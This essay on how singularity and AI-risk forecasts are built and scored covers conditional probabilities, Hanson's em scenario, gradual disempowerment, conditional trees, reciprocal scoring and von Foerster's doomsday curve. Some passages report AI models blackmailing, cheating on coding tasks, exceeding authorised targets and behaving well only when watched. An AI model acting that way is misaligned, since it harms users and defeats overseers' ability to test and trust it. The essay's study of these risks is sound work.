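Yudkowsky's main example is the election forecaster Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver described six "stages of doom" facing Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination. He put Trump's chances at about 2 per cent, roughly equivalent to a 50 per cent chance of surviving each stage. Trump won the nomination, and Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes Silver as admitting that "we basically got the Republican race wrong".

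A candidate who survives the first stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so the forecaster should give the later stages higher probabilities. If Trump's chances had been 50 per cent at the first stage and then 70, 80, 90, 95 and 95 per cent, his overall chance would have been about 23 per cent. Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* argues that it was possible to recognise Trump as a serious contender at some point between July 2015 and January 2016, before the first vote. His victory does not prove that the original 2 per cent estimate was wrong, though, since unlikely things sometimes happen.

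In the extreme case, the first step determines all the others. Suppose a jar contains sweets of only one colour, which is equally likely to be red, green or blue. The chance that the first ten sweets drawn are all red is one in three. Treating the draws as independent and raising one third to the tenth power would wrongly give one in 59,049.

Yudkowsky called one of Kaufman's own estimates an "egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman had multiplied the probabilities of the steps needed for cryonics to work, which would mean future doctors reviving someone whose body was frozen after death. He replies that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, and that he knew of only one serious route to revival. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and had decided beforehand what probability would persuade him to sign up. He concedes that it is hard to fully imagine what one would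 believe after seeing the earlier steps succeed. But he thinks two alleged failures are too few to condemn the method, which businesses often use to estimate how many potential customers will buy. Those businesses, however, have records for each stage, which a forecaster of the singularity lacks.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, used the method to estimate how likely transformative AGI is to arrive by 2043, meaning AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Their estimate for each step assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

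| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers find the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI systems learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running them costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Industry greatly expands production of chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
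| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They answer that their steps are general enough to cover many routes, and that their estimates are conditional. For example, if capable AI exists, they expect industry to build chip factories far faster, but also expect more regulation and a greater risk of war.

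They invite readers to substitute their own numbers, and say it is difficult to get above 10 per cent. To reach that figure, the ten steps would have to average about 79 per cent instead of 58. Treating the running-cost step as certain would raise the total only to 2.5 per cent. Readers who disagree with the conclusion therefore need to reject several estimates or show that some steps are unnecessary.

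The result depends partly on the definition. AI that could replace every office worker but could not control a cheap robot would not meet it, although such AI would change society enormously. The result therefore does not give the chance of a singularity in a looser sense. The estimates also date from 2023, and anyone repeating the exercise would have to account for progress since then.

### Many routes to one outcome

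A broad claim can be likely even when every detailed version of it is unlikely. Suppose people could first lose control of AI in any of twenty ways, each with a probability of 4 per cent, and only one of them can come first. The chance that people lose control in one of these ways is then 80 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore present their story of humanity's defeat as an illustration and be very confident of its ending without contradicting themselves.

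How much multiple routes raise a forecast's probability depends on what the routes have in common. For superintelligence to kill everyone, someone must build it, and it must act in a way that people cannot survive. If the chance of both happening is 30 per cent, the combined probability of the routes cannot exceed 30 per cent, however many there are. Hopeful forecasts have the same limit, since even dozens of ways to cure a disease will not help people who cannot get the treatment.

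Listing routes to an outcome can inflate its estimated probability, just as listing steps can shrink it. Ten independent routes with a 10 per cent chance each give a 65 per cent chance that at least one happens. If the routes all depend on the same uncertain discovery, that chance could be much lower.

Tversky and Kahneman warn that when people judge probability by imagining scenarios instead of calculating, they tend to favour an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps over an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways. For example, they may think a plan is more likely to succeed than to fail when the two are equally probable. The same bias favours a smooth account of how AI ends poverty over the many things that could go wrong.

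### Scenarios and *The Age of Em*

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome was feasible and help set limits on its probability, but were often misleading as the main way of estimating it. They also pointed out that a forecast must risk being wrong to be worth much. "Inflation will be between 6 and 9 per cent" may be more useful than "between 3 and 12 per cent", although it is less likely to be right. Scenario writers, including the AI 2027 team, say that writing out who does what, and when, exposes assumptions that a summary would hide.

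Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) is a good test of this defence because few forecasts of a transformed world are so detailed. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, assumes that people learn to copy individual human brains into computers, and he calls the copies "ems", short for emulations. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, ems would require fast and cheap computers, detailed brain scans and good models of brain cells. Hanson then asks what a society of ems would be like.

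Robin Hanson predicts before he judges. According to a passage quoted in Bet On It's *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he looks for what is likely to happen "if no special effort is made to avoid it". Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2016) describes his answers as relatively ordinary, even when his questions would scare away mainstream academics. He takes these answers from standard, though often obscure, academic work wherever possible.

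In the Overcoming Bias post *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson presents his book as an expert account of what would happen if cheap ems were the next huge social change, but claims less expertise on how likely that is. In a reply quoted by Econlib, he says that the age of ems would last only a year or two of human time, and that he can say little about what would follow.

Hanson's reviewers disagree about how far these limits protect him. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) is very favorable. According to Hanson, Alexander accepts nearly all the claims within the book's main focus but disagrees about how likely the first step, the em scenario itself, is.

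The economist Bryan Caplan doubts the later steps too. In Econlib (2016), he praises Hanson for taking the future seriously, but thinks the book tacitly assumes that ems are as human as anyone else. Caplan argues that if Hanson were neutral on that question, about half the book would be about biological humans, instead of about 2 per cent. He also wants extraordinary evidence for the prediction that the economy would double every month.

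Hanson had asked how accurate he would be compared with tenured social scientists given the same task, and Caplan answered on Econlib that he would put Hanson at the 20th percentile. Caplan's most serious objection was that no simple standard theory can predict whose brains people will choose to copy. If they choose the most robot-like people and treat the copies as slaves, he argued, at least 90 per cent of Hanson's details are wrong.

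Many of Hanson's details follow from the same assumptions, so they are likely to be right or wrong together. He therefore should not multiply hundreds of separate probabilities as if the details were independent. If he is right about who gets copied, the combined probability is much higher than that calculation would suggest, but a mistake about this would make most of the book wrong.

Caplan, in Bet On It's *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, reads Hanson as predicting a great life for biological humans and thinks this underestimates the danger. Ems would live so fast that many generations would pass in a human year. In the exchange on Econlib, Caplan calculates that even if each generation had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing humanity's property, the chance over a year would be around 40 per cent, which implies about a hundred generations. But he assumes the risk is the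 same for each generation. If fifty generations had left people's property alone, that would be some evidence that the next would too, just as Trump's survival in the early primaries was evidence about his chances in later ones. Hanson replies that he offered only "a reasonable hope" of survival.

A reader who wants to know what will happen still needs the probability of the first step. Bayesian Investor's greatest doubt about the assumptions in Hanson's book was whether human-level intelligence is really so hard to understand. If researchers could build it without copying a brain, ems might not come first. By 2026, companies had built very capable AI by training it on data, without copying brains, so ems look much less likely to be the next huge social change. Hanson's account of an em society could still be correct if ems came first, but nobody has been able to test it.

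According to notes published by AI Impacts, Hanson wants futurists to explore scenarios roughly in proportion to how likely they are, with some extra weight for extreme consequences. The researcher Anders Sandberg gives a different reason to value Hanson's book. In aleph.se's *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em*, he expects most readers to disagree with large parts of it, and thinks their disagreements will lead to further work. This is possible because Hanson says enough for readers to find the assumption they reject.

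### Steps left out of the story

Hanson's method also leaves out deliberate efforts to prevent the future he describes. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects to a similar omission in recent accounts of **gradual disempowerment**. In these accounts, people lose influence bit by bit, rather than in a sudden takeover, as AI takes over more of the economy, culture and government, until the loss is irreversible.

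Jedlička focuses on two 2025 papers, one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and one by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. He welcomes their attention to society as well as technology, but argues that they include only feedback that worsens the danger, such as economic disruption that weakens institutions, and leave out feedback that might slow it. In his view, people who lose their jobs or freedom will organise, and some may revolt. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 for rules on the use of AI.

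Whether adding all this makes the scenarios less probable, by adding more factors to multiply, depends on what the original scenarios claim. "People gradually lose control" covers futures in which they resist and fail, as well as futures in which they never resist, so mentioning resistance does not lower its probability. "People gradually lose control without serious opposition" is narrower and therefore less probable, whether or not the writer mentions the opposition. Jedlička thinks both papers come close to the narrower claim, though he notes that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-assisted security forces to contain any revolution. Stating that expectation lets readers judge the probability of that step too.

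Jedlička also thinks the expectation of a technological singularity could cause a break in society before the technology arrives, for instance by provoking enough opposition to stop its development. He calls this a "social singularity". His own story of a conflict between "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals" also has many steps, and each uncertain step lowers its probability. But he offers it as one possibility among several. He wants scenario writers to describe branching paths instead of a single line, so that a strike, a war or a new law can lead to different futures.

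If a writer gave each branch a probability, and the branches covered every possibility without overlapping, the probabilities would have to add up to 100 per cent, so making the smooth path more likely would make others less likely. Jedlička assigns no probabilities, and he concedes that he has not turned his list of social mechanisms into a systematic procedure for building scenarios. His historical examples are good reasons to expect resistance. But resistance can fail, as it did when the machine-breakers of 1811 tried to stop the power loom, and the examples cannot show how often it would succeed against AI.

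## How could a forecast about life after a singularity be checked?

A forecaster's probabilities can be consistent with one another and still be badly wrong. Weather forecasters test theirs against the weather that follows. Any other forecast can be tested this way only if someone resolves it, which means settling it as true or false by a stated criterion at a stated time.

### Scoring an ordinary forecast

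Forecasting researchers often use the Brier score. For a single yes-or-no event, it is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 90 per cent to an event that happened scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01. If the event did not happen, the score is (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81. Someone who says 50 per cent every time always scores 0.25.

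Forecasters can expect the best score if they report what they believe. Suppose someone thinks an event has a 70 per cent chance. If they report 70 per cent, their expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If they report 100 per cent to sound confident, their expected score worsens to 0.30, because they score 1 whenever the event doesn't happen.

One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since events with a 90 per cent chance fail to happen one time in ten. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, can be measured only over many forecasts. Because some questions are harder than others, the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open ranks people by how much more accurate they were than the crowd, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. A singularity would happen once at most, so nobody can build a record of forecasting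 what follows one.

### Did AGI arrive in September 2026?

Before anyone can score a forecast, they have to know what would make it true. Kurzweil's prediction that most consumer goods will be free in the 2030s does not specify which goods count or whether a good paid for by advertising is free. Even simpler claims about when a singularity will arrive can be hard to settle.

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, declared the "AGI era" at a press briefing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual work people can. The evidence was Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. A system has to work out each game's rules and goals and then plan its moves, as Buntz (2026) explains in *GPT-6 Astra scores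 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published two scores for Astra on the same day, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent, using different harnesses (the software that connects a model to a test). The standard harness let Astra carry forward notes that it chose to keep. The other also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes a member of the foundation calling it the best model they have ever tested. But the foundation was not claiming that Astra was AGI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

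People disagreed partly about which score described the model. In an earlier argument over GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet had ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings that any customer could use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. By his rule, the higher score counts if the features behind it are general. People also disagreed about what any score could prove. A perfect score shows great skill at unfamiliar games, but someone who thinks an AGI must be able to run a laboratory would also want evidence of that.

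Forecasters can avoid such arguments by naming a judge in advance. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve forecasts, asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) outlines a "resolution council" that could rule on questions no other source can answer. Naming a judge makes it clear who will decide the question, but forecasters are then partly predicting the judge's opinions.

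Exact thresholds are another remedy. In *Conditional Trees*, an FRI study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) turned the vague idea of AI taking over administrative power into a question with measurable criteria. The answer is yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country prevent at least 5 per cent of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, freeze assets affecting at least 1 per cent of the population for over a year, or meet one of three similar conditions. Such criteria may still give the wrong answer. A software fault could keep 5 per cent of voters from the polls without any AI gaining power, and an AI could gain enormous influence without freezing any bank accounts. The question writers therefore checked each draft for such cases.

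### Deadlines, conditions and judges

No one can show that a forecast without a deadline is wrong, because it could still come true later. Moravec wrote that machines would take over "sooner or later", so he could still be right however long people stay in charge. A forecaster who is unsure of the timing can give a probability for each of several dates, such as 10 per cent by 2035 and 40 per cent by 2050, and people can score each probability as its date passes.

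Conditional forecasts, such as Amodei's and that of Yudkowsky and Soares, can't be scored if their condition never holds. If Yudkowsky and Soares convinced governments to ban superintelligence, for example, nobody would learn whether their forecast was right. People may also disagree about whether the condition holds. Amodei's ten years end in 2036 if Astra is powerful AI in his sense, but they haven't started if it isn't.

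Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, warn against reading a conditional forecast as a claim about causes. A forecaster who believes that masks save lives might still expect more deaths from COVID-19 if the government requires masks, because governments are more likely to require them in a severe outbreak. Similarly, someone who doesn't think pausing AI development is dangerous might still expect more deaths from AI in a world that pauses, because a disaster is the most likely reason for a pause.

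Extinction would also leave nobody to score the forecasts. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 20 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone by 2100, and gives that as their forecast. If people are still alive in 2100, the forecaster scores 0.04, while a rival who said zero gets a perfect score of 0. If everyone is dead, neither gets a score. Forecasters who care about their record therefore have an incentive to say zero, whatever they believe. FRI defines extinction as a population below 5,000, so some people could in theory survive to judge the forecasts. The question appears in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series on a public forecasting site. The series closes in July 2100, when few of today's forecasters will be alive.

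There may also be no one who can reliably judge whether a hopeful forecast has come true. Kurzweil expects people to merge with AI. If they did, and reported that their consciousness had expanded, an outsider could not easily tell whether it had or whether the merger had changed what they meant by "consciousness".

### Falsifiability and a weaker test

Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show it to be false. "If anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will be dead within ten years" is falsifiable, because a single survivor in the eleventh year would refute it. But this test can only be carried out after someone has built superintelligence, so it can't help people decide whether to build it.

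A more useful test is whether the theory makes some earlier observation more or less likely. Suppose an observer gives a 20 per cent chance to the theory that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. The observer also thinks a certain warning sign has a 50 per cent chance of appearing by 2030 if the theory is true, and a 25 per cent chance if it is false. The overall chance of the sign is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 30 per cent. If the sign appears, the probability of the theory rises to 0.1/0.3, or about 33 per cent. If it has not appeared by then, the probability falls to 0.1/0.7, or about 14 per cent.

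Neither the appearance nor the absence of the predicted sign is conclusive, but anyone who would count its appearance as evidence for the theory has to count its absence as evidence against it, at least slightly.

### *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of failing even this weaker test. They ask for testable predictions about earlier systems, not for an unfriendly superintelligence as proof, and find no such predictions in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three have a stake in the answer because they co-founded the AI company Mechanize and, by their own account, their critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world.

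Barnett and colleagues' main example is the friendliness of present AI. They think Yudkowsky and Soares's theory would most naturally predict that AI plots to kill everyone, yet the millions of people who use AI every day, often in situations unlike anything in its training, rarely if ever catch it doing so. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or how easily developers would get such capable systems to behave in a friendly way, and that the two have always claimed afterwards that their theory allowed for the new evidence.

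In a passage the essay quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate this argument and reply that an AI's friendly behaviour reveals little about its motives, because developers trained it to behave that way. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. But people know a great deal about coworkers and their motives from long experience, which they don't have with AI.

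Yudkowsky and Soares claim some evidence from existing systems. Their online appendix lists six kinds of bad behaviour, including one model's blackmail, another's regular cheating on coding tasks, and chatbots driving users to delusion. They say one would expect this if AI systems have alien drives, but not if they were easy to make nice. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and cheating are typically human, so the list supports the opposite conclusion. The list may support neither conclusion, because developers train these models on human writing, which would make human-like misbehaviour unsurprising whatever drives the models had.

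Yudkowsky and Soares could be right to treat bad behaviour as stronger evidence than good behaviour. Suppose a system would behave well in 95 per cent of tests if it had dangerous motives and in 99 per cent if it did not. One good result would barely lower the odds that its motives are dangerous, while one bad result would multiply those odds by five. But a hundred good results would cut the odds to about a sixtieth of their starting value if the tests were independent. The disagreement is therefore about how independent the tests are. If a system has learned to behave well whenever it might be under observation, its millions of friendly conversations are closer to one test than to millions of independent ones.

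The essay is also not entirely consistent. If the theory predicts that people would catch AI systems plotting, it is testable and the evidence so far counts against it, which is a different fault from being unfalsifiable. Barnett and colleagues suggest that Yudkowsky and Soares either reinterpret their old claims or made them too vague. Quoting those claims would have helped readers judge this, but the essay quotes only the book and its online material.

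Barnett and colleagues' essay also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one reader objected to the demand that only empirical evidence should count. The objection is reasonable, since an argument can be a good reason to believe something that nobody has yet observed. But an argument is only as good as its premises, and some of these, such as the comparison between training and evolution, are claims about the world that people can investigate.

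Other defenders say that success with weak systems does not test the central claim that people will have only one try with a system strong enough to defeat them. Barnett and colleagues doubt that a sharp line separates such systems from weaker ones. They expect a long period in which AI can resist control in some circumstances but not others, as a company like Microsoft can today, and in which people find and fix problems.

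These views are hard to test when their proponents haven't said beforehand what they expect, as a recent result shows. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a very hard task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Barnett and colleagues could treat this as a problem found and fixed, while Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a cleverer system would learn to pass such tests whatever its motives.

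Some people who fear AI have said in advance what would make them less worried. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger and asked them to find questions resolving by 2030 that would change their minds. The concerned group put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent, according to the study's abstract. One question was whether AI would show a set of dangerous capabilities. The paper explains that a "no" would make the concerned group less worried, because years of progress would have passed without those capabilities appearing. The sceptics, who seldom found theoretical arguments persuasive, would take real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities seriously.

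These participants do not represent Yudkowsky and Soares, who are far more certain, but they show that someone can believe in serious danger and still name a test of that belief. Barnett and colleagues should also name a test of their view. They think the most plausible future risks have direct precedents in existing systems, so a grave harm of a kind that no earlier system had shown would be evidence against their view.

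### Looking for early signs

FRI's conditional trees are a systematic way to find such tests. Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and related risks and three superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The method has four main steps:

- Each interviewee estimates the probability of the final outcome, in this case that AI causes human extinction by 2100.
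- They name earlier events that would shift this estimate a good deal and that are at least 10 per cent likely, usually at three dates, and say what their new estimate would be after each.
- A team of writers turns these events into questions with exact criteria. The study produced 75.
- Other forecasters, here eight superforecasters, estimate how likely each event is and how far it would change their own view of the final outcome.

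The researchers then calculate each question's "value of information", which measures how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 2 per cent, and would raise that estimate to 11 per cent if a certain event happened and lower it to 1 per cent if it didn't. If the event has a 10 per cent chance, the average change is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.8 percentage points. A far more shocking event might raise the estimate to 50 per cent, but if it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance, the average change is about 0.1 points. McCaslin and colleagues use a more elaborate measure, the share of the uncertainty about the final outcome that the answer would remove on average.

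They compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. These were the top five from each group:

| Question | Where it came from | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI takes over administrative powers | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
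| Developers have to disable an AI that seeks power | Interviews | 1.59% |
| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible | Interviews | 1.37% |
| OpenAI-style "superalignment" succeeds | Forecasting sites | 0.28% |
| Kurzweil wins or loses his Turing test bet | Forecasting sites | 0.27% |
| Brain emulation | Forecasting sites | 0.23% |
| Machines match human intelligence | Forecasting sites | 0.14% |
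| Restrictions on computing power | Forecasting sites | 0.13% |

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the sites. For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant. The comparison is a little unfair to the sites, which choose questions because they are interesting in themselves, not as clues to extinction.

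Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor have a bet on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. It is among the best-known tests of an arrival claim, but its outcome would remove less than a third of one per cent of these forecasters' uncertainty about extinction. Even the best question in the study would remove less than 7 per cent.

Conditional trees measure what people expect would change their minds, not how likely the outcome is. Those expectations may be wrong, since a forecaster may find reasons to discount a warning sign when it appears. McCaslin and colleagues propose to check after 2030 whether people revised their views as they had said they would. The judgements also came from only eight people, who made some of them within a minute. Most of the 21 experts interviewed were worried about AI, and 13 put the risk of extinction above 10 per cent.

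*All forecasting is conditional forecasting* raises a more basic difficulty. People often disagree because they see the world differently, so a list of events chosen by one side may leave out what matters to the other. The superforecasters in McCaslin and colleagues' study learned most from questions about concrete harm, while the experts also wanted to know whether researchers had succeeded in aligning AI (getting it to do what people intend).

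The method could work equally well for hopeful forecasts. Someone who expects AI to double human lifespans could say how far death rates among 70-year-olds should fall by 2035, and how much less confident they would be in their forecast if the rates stayed the same.

### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring lets organisers score forecasts now on a question that nobody can settle for decades. They divide skilled forecasters into separate groups and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects everyone else to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to choose.

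Forecasters rewarded for agreeing could also settle on a careless answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and winning a prize if all three agree. They could all say 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Each of these outcomes is stable, because anyone who changed their answer alone would lose the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always works hard, and that hard work leads everyone to the same answer, they have to work hard too to match hers.

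The researchers tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions about the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third by lottery. The median scores, where lower is better, were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the panel-matching group and −0.34 for the lottery group. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes each person thought possible, the panel-matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group but still better than the lottery group.

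So people can forecast well when they are rewarded for predicting other forecasters. But these forecasts covered familiar subjects and looked less than four weeks ahead, and the panel they were meant to match was itself accurate, with a median score of −0.87. No one knows whether any panel is as accurate about life after a singularity.

In a second study, in the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted American deaths from COVID-19 as things stood and under 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams worked separately and ranked the policies by lives saved in 2020 in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Later research supported parts of the ranking, such as the small benefit of banning gatherings of more than 50 people, but the evidence was weaker for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had ranked as the best single policy.

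The forecasters were skilled and were rewarded for agreeing with each other, but their forecasts of total deaths were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual toll was almost 379,000. The median for 2021 was about 110,000, and that year's toll had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September. The ranking of policies could still be right, since it depends on differences between forecasts.

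Forecasters can agree and still be wrong, because they can share a mistake. Suppose a hundred people estimate a probability. A shared false assumption makes every estimate 10 points too low, and each person's independent errors move it about another 20 points up or down. Averaging the estimates shrinks the independent errors to about 2 points but leaves the shared error at 10. People who forecast a singularity often read the same few authors, so shared errors are likely.

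Reciprocal scoring can also penalise someone who knows better. A forecaster who has found a good reason to put a risk at 30 per cent, but expects the other group to say 2 per cent, gets the best score by saying 2 per cent. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams to reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has a 10 per cent chance of finding the same information, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 per cent. A large team therefore helps when the information is in an obscure article, but not when it is an argument that most of the other team would read and reject. In a survey after the COVID-19 study, seven of 19 participants admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though they put the average difference at only 15 per cent.

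The score therefore measures how well someone predicts a skilled group's opinion. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock still favour such measures where no objective score exists. They argue that even modest gains in knowledge, limited to plans one to five years ahead, could save many lives in expectation.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

FRI combined several of these ideas in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about dangers to humanity, explained their reasoning and tried to persuade one another. According to FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1 per cent. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

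Months of discussion changed few minds, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that people looked more for evidence that confirmed their views when there was less risk of an embarrassing result. They note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. This fits their explanation, but people who sincerely expected the danger to come late would make the same forecasts. Some participants blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies to written comments and forgetting the details by the time they came.

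The participants who best predicted the others' views gave lower estimates of every risk. The logic of reciprocal scoring therefore favours the lower estimates. But people tend to assume that others think as they do, which makes predicting others' views harder for anyone with an unusual opinion, whether or not that opinion is correct.

Accuracy on short-range questions might be a better guide to whom to believe. By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could resolve 38 of the 172 questions in its existential risk tournament. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more, and both were too optimistic about green technology. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at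 the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. As single forecasts, these have Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84.

FRI then compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of the long-range risks. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so more accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others. Forecasting skill could still help with long-range questions. Many of the 38 questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and individual participants failed to beat a simple prediction of no change. Such questions do not distinguish well between people who understand AI and people who don't.

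The full report, as quoted by a reader of the institute's announcement, also found "surprisingly high levels of agreement" between the most and least worried participants on 45 shorter-range indicators. When both sides make the same prediction, its outcome is not evidence for one side over the other.

Forecasters have no results to learn from, so their numbers may be unstable. When FRI asked members of the public to give the chance of extinction as odds, such as one in a million, instead of as a percentage, their estimates were lower by a factor of about a million. An FRI employee thought the tournament's participants would be less affected by the format, but nobody had tested them. The next questions resolve in 2030. They include the one about Bostrom and AGI, to which the superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance and the experts 9 per cent.

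## How accurate have past singularity forecasts been?

A singularity forecast came due on Friday, 13 November 2026. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had predicted in *Science* that world population would approach infinity on that day if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Like later forecasters of AI, they drew a conclusion about humanity's fate from a feedback loop and a curve that fitted the past very well.

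### The doomsday equation

The simplest equation for a growing population is

dN/dt = αN

where N is the number of individuals and α is the yearly growth per individual, births minus deaths. If α stays constant, growth is exponential. In a crowded population α usually falls as N rises, because individuals compete for food, and growth levels off. Fruit flies in a milk bottle follow this pattern.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, suggested that people are different because they can communicate and cooperate. A larger population might be better at overcoming the dangers around it, so that α rises with N:

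α = α₀N^(1/k)

The solution is N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, which becomes infinite at the date t₀. They fitted this curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and obtained

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 per cent. For 1960, the time left is 66.87 years. Raised to the power 0.99, this is about 64.1, which gives a population of 2.8 billion. The actual population was about 3 billion.

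On von Foerster's curve, each doubling takes about half the time that remains before the curve reaches infinity. Starting in 1960, the first doubling would take about 34 years, the next 17 and the one after that 8, so infinitely many doublings fit into 67 years. An exponential curve never reaches infinity because its doublings all take the same amount of time.

The exact day was partly a joke. The figure 2026.87 falls in mid-November 2026, give or take five and a half years. According to Kosmo's *Freitag, der 13* (2026), von Foerster chose a symbolic day within that range, a Friday the 13th that was also his birthday.

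Von Foerster and colleagues also claimed that the date was stable. They wrote that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, each using the population figures of their time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers chose their formula after seeing the whole series of figures, and none of the three rulers would have had a reason to choose it.

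### How long the forecast looked good

The table compares the formula with the actual population, in billions. The last column is the yearly growth rate the formula requires, which is 0.99 divided by the number of years left.

| Date | Formula | Actual | Growth required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
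| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14.4% |
| 13 November 2026 | Infinite | 8.3 | Infinite |

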